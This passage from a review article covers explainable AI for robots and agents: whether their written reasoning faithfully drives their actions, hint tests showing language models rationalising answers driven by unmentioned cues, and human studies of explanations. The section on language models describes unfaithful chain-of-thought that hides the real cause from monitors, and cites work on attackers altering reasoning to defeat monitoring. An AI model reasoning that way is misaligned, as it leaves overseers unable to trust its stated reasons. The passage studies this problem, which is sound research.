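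Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so the model chose an action before explaining it. This consistently improved performance in both driving and handling objects. Writing the reasoning first helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse, perhaps because any error in the text could affect the action. The researchers had also trained the models differently, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of order. They therefore also tested a model trained to reason first by making it act first.

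When a robot explains a decision after making it, the explanation is post-hoc, even though the same network produced both. Editing that text can't change the action the robot has already chosen. Developers may therefore have to choose between the best performance and an explanation that affects the decision.

### Matching text and actions

Some researchers try to make a robot's actions match the text it writes. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that standard training doesn't directly reward this match, so a robot can write about one subgoal and pursue another. Its method scores possible sequences of actions by whether they would achieve the written subgoal.

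Foutter and colleagues check more of the reasoning with Pinocchio, a trained critic that checks for inconsistencies among the scene, the robot's description of it, the reason for a manoeuvre, the chosen manoeuvre and the actual movement. Using its scores as a reward during training improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over training that only matched actions to text, and by 18% over training that only reduced driving errors.

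They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. The delivery robot might always write "the battery is low" before charging, and be right every time, even though another part of its network makes the decision without using the text.

To learn more about what causes a car's actions, Foutter and colleagues also edited images to create rare situations. If a car changes lane because a fallen tree is blocking the road, it should continue straight when the tree is removed from the image. The model trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive to such changes as a leading existing model. This is evidence that the car responds to the tree, but a network could respond correctly without using its written reasoning.

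### Written reasoning in language models

A language-model agent, such as a program that books deliveries and answers customers' emails, may also write out its reasoning before it acts. This looks self-explainable because the agent produces the text itself and then uses it as input. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, classify such built-in reasoning as "intrinsic" but list faithfulness as a separate goal. The distinction matters because the network can still use the rest of its input, including anything the text doesn't mention.

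Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model changes its answer to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

If a hint changed a model's answer to B but the model gives another argument for B, its explanation leaves out an important cause. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that language models could base answers on superficial cues and then rationalise them. It also describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or added errors to it and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

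Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but the test used only hints about the user's opinion. The paper also cites evidence that models' private reasoning may be more faithful than the answers they show to users.

Models' stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be unsound, and the pattern suggests that something else led to the answer. Reasoning models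 were more faithful overall, but not completely.

Unfaithful reasoning is a practical problem for anyone who monitors an agent by reading what it writes. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model's reasoning can seem faithful but omit the facts that a monitor needs. Trinh and colleagues cite two studies with contrasting results. Emmons and colleagues found that when a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the necessary steps have to appear in the text. Shiromani and Richter assumed an attacker who could alter the reasoning directly, and found that monitors performed far worse on the cases where nothing else would catch the problem.

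Another approach is to compare an agent's behaviour with independent records. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) checks whether an agent had evidence for what it did, and separates the agent's own notes from outside information, such as a tool's output. If an agent tells a customer that a parcel has arrived, and its only evidence is its own note, the method can identify that outside confirmation is missing. This helps people decide whether to trust the message, but an agent could have good evidence for an action and still have taken it for another reason.

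### A test for self-explainable text

The best test would combine editing the text with changing the other inputs. Suppose the delivery robot writes "The battery is low, so I will charge" before going to its charger. An engineer could make four changes:

| Change | Expected result if the text explains the choice |
|---|---|
| Reword the text without changing its meaning | The robot still charges |
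| Change the text to "The path is clear and the battery is charged, so I will go forward" | The robot goes forward |
| Keep the original text and change the robot's other inputs | The robot still charges |
| Charge the battery and let the robot write new text | The text and the action both change |

Changing the meaning of the robot's reasoning text shows whether the text affects its choice. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning checks that the robot is responding to the meaning and not just to the edit. Keeping the text fixed while changing everything else shows whether the text leaves out an important cause. For example, if the robot relied on a hidden hint, removing the hint would change its answer even though the reasoning stayed the same. Charging the battery checks that the robot's statement about the battery depends on its actual charge.

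An agent can reasonably be called self-explainable if it passes all four tests across the kinds of decision it has to explain. DeepThinkVLA only partly passes. Changing its reasoning affected its actions, but so did changing its instruction while the reasoning stayed correct. A model that explains itself after acting fails because editing its explanation can't change an action it has already taken.

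Foutter and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness is similarly strict. If someone changes a written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other way to keep it in its lane. A car built this way would have trustworthy explanations, but it would be dangerous because it would carry out a mistaken written decision even if that meant hitting a wall. A safer design would let the text determine the plan but let a separate safety system stop the car. The safety system would need to record its own reason for stopping, because the written plan would no longer explain what the car did.

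## What people gain from each kind of explanation

A faithful explanation is useful only if it helps someone. A pedestrian needs to predict the delivery robot's next move, a council may have to choose the better of two robots, a depot worker has to load parcels alongside a robot, and a customer has to trust it. Experiments with people have measured prediction, choice between agents, teamwork and trust, and an explanation that improves one often leaves another unchanged.

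### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues found that their causal explanations clearly improved people's predictions. They showed four groups of 30 people five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group received no explanations. The other three could ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it hadn't taken a different one. Of these, one group received a causal explanation, another received a more detailed causal explanation, and the third received a sentence naming the variables that the action was likely to increase.

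Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They averaged 5.5 correct predictions with the causal explanations, 5.1 with the detailed version, 4.5 with the named variables and 4.2 with no explanation. The standard causal explanations did significantly better than both the named variables and no explanation. In four of the clips, the agent did something new that people could work out only by combining earlier explanations. Participants did only slightly worse on these, which suggests they hadn't simply memorised the answers.

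*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) found that saliency maps and reward decomposition did not clearly improve people's predictions of what an agent would do. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of the objects on the map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each point, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received.

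No group consistently predicted the agent's actions better than the others, and none improved over the session. When the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, the group without explanations predicted best, and one member reasoned simply that this enemy was the weakest. The group with both explanations did worst, and some of its members said they had tried to account for everything they had seen. Later, the agent attacked a fort that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and every group did worse than random guessing. The agent never had a rule of attacking the weakest enemy, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that someone understands an agent.

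Participants also described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked their answers. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The reward bars seemed to help more than the saliency maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped people find a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to predict these penalties while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units. Only eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. A developer checking an agent before release might value finding such a fault more than a better prediction score.

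*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that saliency maps highlighting objects in Pac-Man were no better than plain screenshots for helping people predict the agent's behaviour. The paper suggests testing the maps on decisions that people can't easily predict from a screenshot. This would be a fairer test, though Anderson and colleagues' participants did badly on counterintuitive decisions even with explanations.

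### Choosing the better agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on the hint pixels. Without saliency maps, 67.7% of people thought this agent mainly used the ball. When everyone watched the same videos again with the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels, and 58.1% judged the other agent to have the more robust strategy. Practice may have helped because the maps always came second, but watching the videos again without them probably wouldn't have drawn so much attention to the hints.

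In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment that separated the effect of saliency maps from the effect of which moments people see. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 people five short clips of each agent. Some saw random clips, and others saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the game.

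Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a small bonus for each correct choice.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Correct choices of agent | Satisfaction when analysing strategy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% | 3.17 |
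| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 2.5 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

People who saw random clips without saliency maps chose the correct agent only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Showing people better clips significantly improved their choices. Adding saliency maps to random clips may also have helped, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Adding the maps made almost no difference when people already had good clips.

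Most participants didn't mention the maps' green highlighting when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was widely spread, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps may have been more useful to people who knew about AI, but only 17 of those who compared agents had advanced AI experience.

The scores for picking objects depend on an answer key that two of the researchers wrote before the study. For the agent rewarded only for power pills, participants gained a point for choosing the pills or Pac-Man and lost one for anything else. If this agent had also learned to watch the ghosts, a participant who noticed this and chose them would have lost a point. The choice between agents is a more reliable measure because the researchers could check it against the agents' actual scores.

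Anyone comparing agents has to decide what "better" means. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which tests explanations that alter the game's image, compares three Pac-Man agents by both score and survival time. The agent with the highest average score, 2,036 points, survived for 708 steps, while the one with the lowest, 944 points, survived for 6,490. A council choosing between two delivery robots would face the same problem if one was faster and the other had fewer collisions.

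### Working with an agent

People working with an agent have less time to study explanations than people watching clips. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested this in the video game Minecraft. A person had to build a house as quickly as possible with a "cobot" (collaborative robot), which was a character in the game. The cobot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build.

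Two small decision trees controlled the cobot. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the cobot's action. People saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, or the full trees with the active path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Explanations didn't improve their knowledge of what was happening on the screen, which they could already see. Both the phrase and the trees helped them understand the cobot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next or how it would respond to different inputs.

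In the second experiment, 30 people who already knew Minecraft built the house alone and then with each of the three displays. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower when they saw both of the cobot's trees than when they saw only the one that chose its actions.

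The trees therefore gave people the best understanding of the cobot without helping them finish sooner. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, so reading the explanations took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after finding two clusters in the building times. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the trees or give people weeks to get used to them.

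The balance could be different with a physical robot. Narayan notes that robots on assembly tasks are often programmed to stop when a person enters their workspace, so workers who can anticipate a robot's movements cause fewer stops. A display that slows workers at first might save time later if it teaches them to stay out of the robot's way.

### Feeling satisfied or trusting

Both experts and novices considered the cobot more intelligent, felt closer to it and rated it more highly as a teammate when they could see its trees than when they had no explanation. People who saw only the tree that chose its actions also trusted it more. If the company had asked experts which display they liked, it might have installed one that slowed them down.

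Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations made people better at predicting the agent, but did not clearly make the agent seem more predictable to them. People rated these explanations as more complete, satisfying and sufficiently detailed than the sentences naming relevant variables, but did not report understanding significantly more. The paper's abstract lists trust among the improvements, but none of the four trust ratings, which included how predictable the agent seemed, differed significantly between groups.

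| Comparison | Predicting the next action | Choosing the better agent | Joint task | Satisfaction or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation or none (Madumal and colleagues) | Better | Not tested | Not tested | Higher rating for sufficient detail; no clear change in trust |
| Saliency and reward bars or neither (Anderson and colleagues) | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested | Not reported |
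| HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, without saliency (Huber and colleagues) | Not tested | Better | Not tested | More satisfied when analysing strategy, but not clearly when choosing an agent |
| Decision trees or no explanation (Paleja and colleagues) | Better | Not tested | No gain for novices; experts slower with explanations | Higher ratings |

People's preferences can also depend on wording. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 people compared explanations of an agent's actions. They preferred text from a language model to text from a fixed template, though both used the same description of the agent's behaviour. They did not prefer explanations written by a person to those from the language model. But the template text also differed in content, often mentioning unhelpful facts such as an object not being in the room.

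Someone who prefers an explanation may not know whether it is true. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) partly addresses this by showing participants what the agent did next before they choose between explanations. This helps them reject an explanation that doesn't fit what the agent did, but it can't reveal one that fits and gives the wrong reason. Milani and colleagues warn that such explanations may increase trust without justifying it.

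For the same reason, higher trust is not always a good result. Huber and colleagues rewarded people for choosing the agent that deserved trust, rather than asking how much they trusted an agent. The more recent *CausalXRL* relies partly on the opinions of experts, who reported that its causal explanations were useful for inspecting an agent in a strategy game. It separately measures the explanations' fidelity, which opinions alone can't establish.

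### Construction or display

None of these experiments shows whether people benefit more from built-in explanations or from ones added afterwards. Paleja and colleagues' cobot used the same kind of decision trees in every condition, so even people who saw no explanation were working with a self-explainable agent. The experiment compared ways of displaying its policy. Huber and colleagues' clips and saliency maps were both post-hoc.

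Anderson and colleagues came closest to comparing built-in and post-hoc explanations. Their agent chose its actions using the values shown in the reward bars, so the bars were built in, while the saliency maps were post-hoc. All four groups watched the same agent, so differences in its behaviour can't explain the results.

The bars show what the agent expects to gain, while the maps show which inputs affect those expectations. They also differ in appearance and in how much reading they require. If people learn more from the bars, the reason could be the information, the format or the way the explanation was made. Anderson and colleagues also calculated a separate map for each kind of reward, so the post-hoc maps depended on the built-in explanation.

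People who received both explanations also had more to read. They ran out of time on seventeen decisions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, receiving both explanations added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added in total.

The task people are given can favour one type of explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asks people to rank the parts of an agent's reward by how much the agent prioritises them. Reward bars nearly show the answer, while people watching clips have to infer it. A question about what the agent does in a rare situation would probably favour clips.

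How well an explanation performs in a study also depends on what it is compared with. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures prediction and satisfaction in the same study, and one of its comparison explanations gives average action values of 9.84 if the agent goes up and 9.66 if it goes down. Even if these numbers are accurate, few people could use them. An explanation in ordinary language might do better simply because it is easier to read.

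Most of these experiments also used games and lasted no more than a few hours. Love and colleagues' evaluation of HEXAR involved a physical robot, but it didn't test whether users could predict the robot's behavior or work with it more easily.

### Separating the two

Suppose two delivery robots behave identically and display the same decision tree. The tree controls one robot, while the other is controlled by a network that the tree copies perfectly. People would see the same things in both cases, so they could respond differently only if someone told them how the explanations were made.

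The way an explanation is made can therefore affect people in a few distinct ways. A copied tree may be wrong about the network. Installing a readable tree may change how the robot behaves. People may also trust an explanation more if they know that it controls the robot. Finally, some displays are available for only one kind of agent. An experiment could separate the first three while keeping the display the same:

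1. Prepare two versions of the robot. The original network controls one. The earlier one-split tree, which tests only the battery, controls the other.
2. Show people no explanation, a short phrase from the tree, or a diagram of the tree. Use the same phrases and diagrams for both robots.
3. Tell half of the people who see an explanation that the tree controls the robot, and the other half that engineers fitted the tree to the robot's behaviour. Explain afterwards which was true.
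4. Have people predict the robot's actions, choose between the two robots and complete a delivery task with one of them. Then ask how satisfied they were and how much they trusted it.
5. Record how long people spend reading, and analyse separately the situations where the tree and the network disagree.

Each of the two robots would need one group that gets no explanation and four that do, making ten groups in total. With 30 people in each group, as in Madumal and colleagues' study, the experiment would need 300 participants.

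The robot's log shows why it's important to measure more than prediction. In 25 of its 100 recorded decisions, the robot had a charged battery and went around an obstacle. Someone who followed the one-split tree exactly would predict all 100 actions of the robot controlled by the tree, but would get those 25 detours wrong for the robot controlled by the network. A person with no explanation might do better by assuming that robots go around obstacles.

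Comparing only prediction scores would favour the built-in tree, even though its robot would drive at obstacles and so be worse to work with. The groups without explanations would show how predictable each robot is on its own, which would help to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the robot's behaviour.

The researchers could then repeat the experiment with the two-split tree, which matches the network in every state. The two robots would behave the same way, so if people who were told different things about the tree reliably differed in trust, the difference would come from what they were told. If the copied tree improved prediction as much as the installed one, the gap in the first experiment probably came from the copy's mistakes.

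A company choosing between two finished robots could use a simpler test. It could have its workers use each robot with the explanations that come with it, then compare accidents, delivery times and workers' opinions. This would help the company decide which robot to buy, but if one did badly, the engineers still wouldn't know whether to change the controller or the display.
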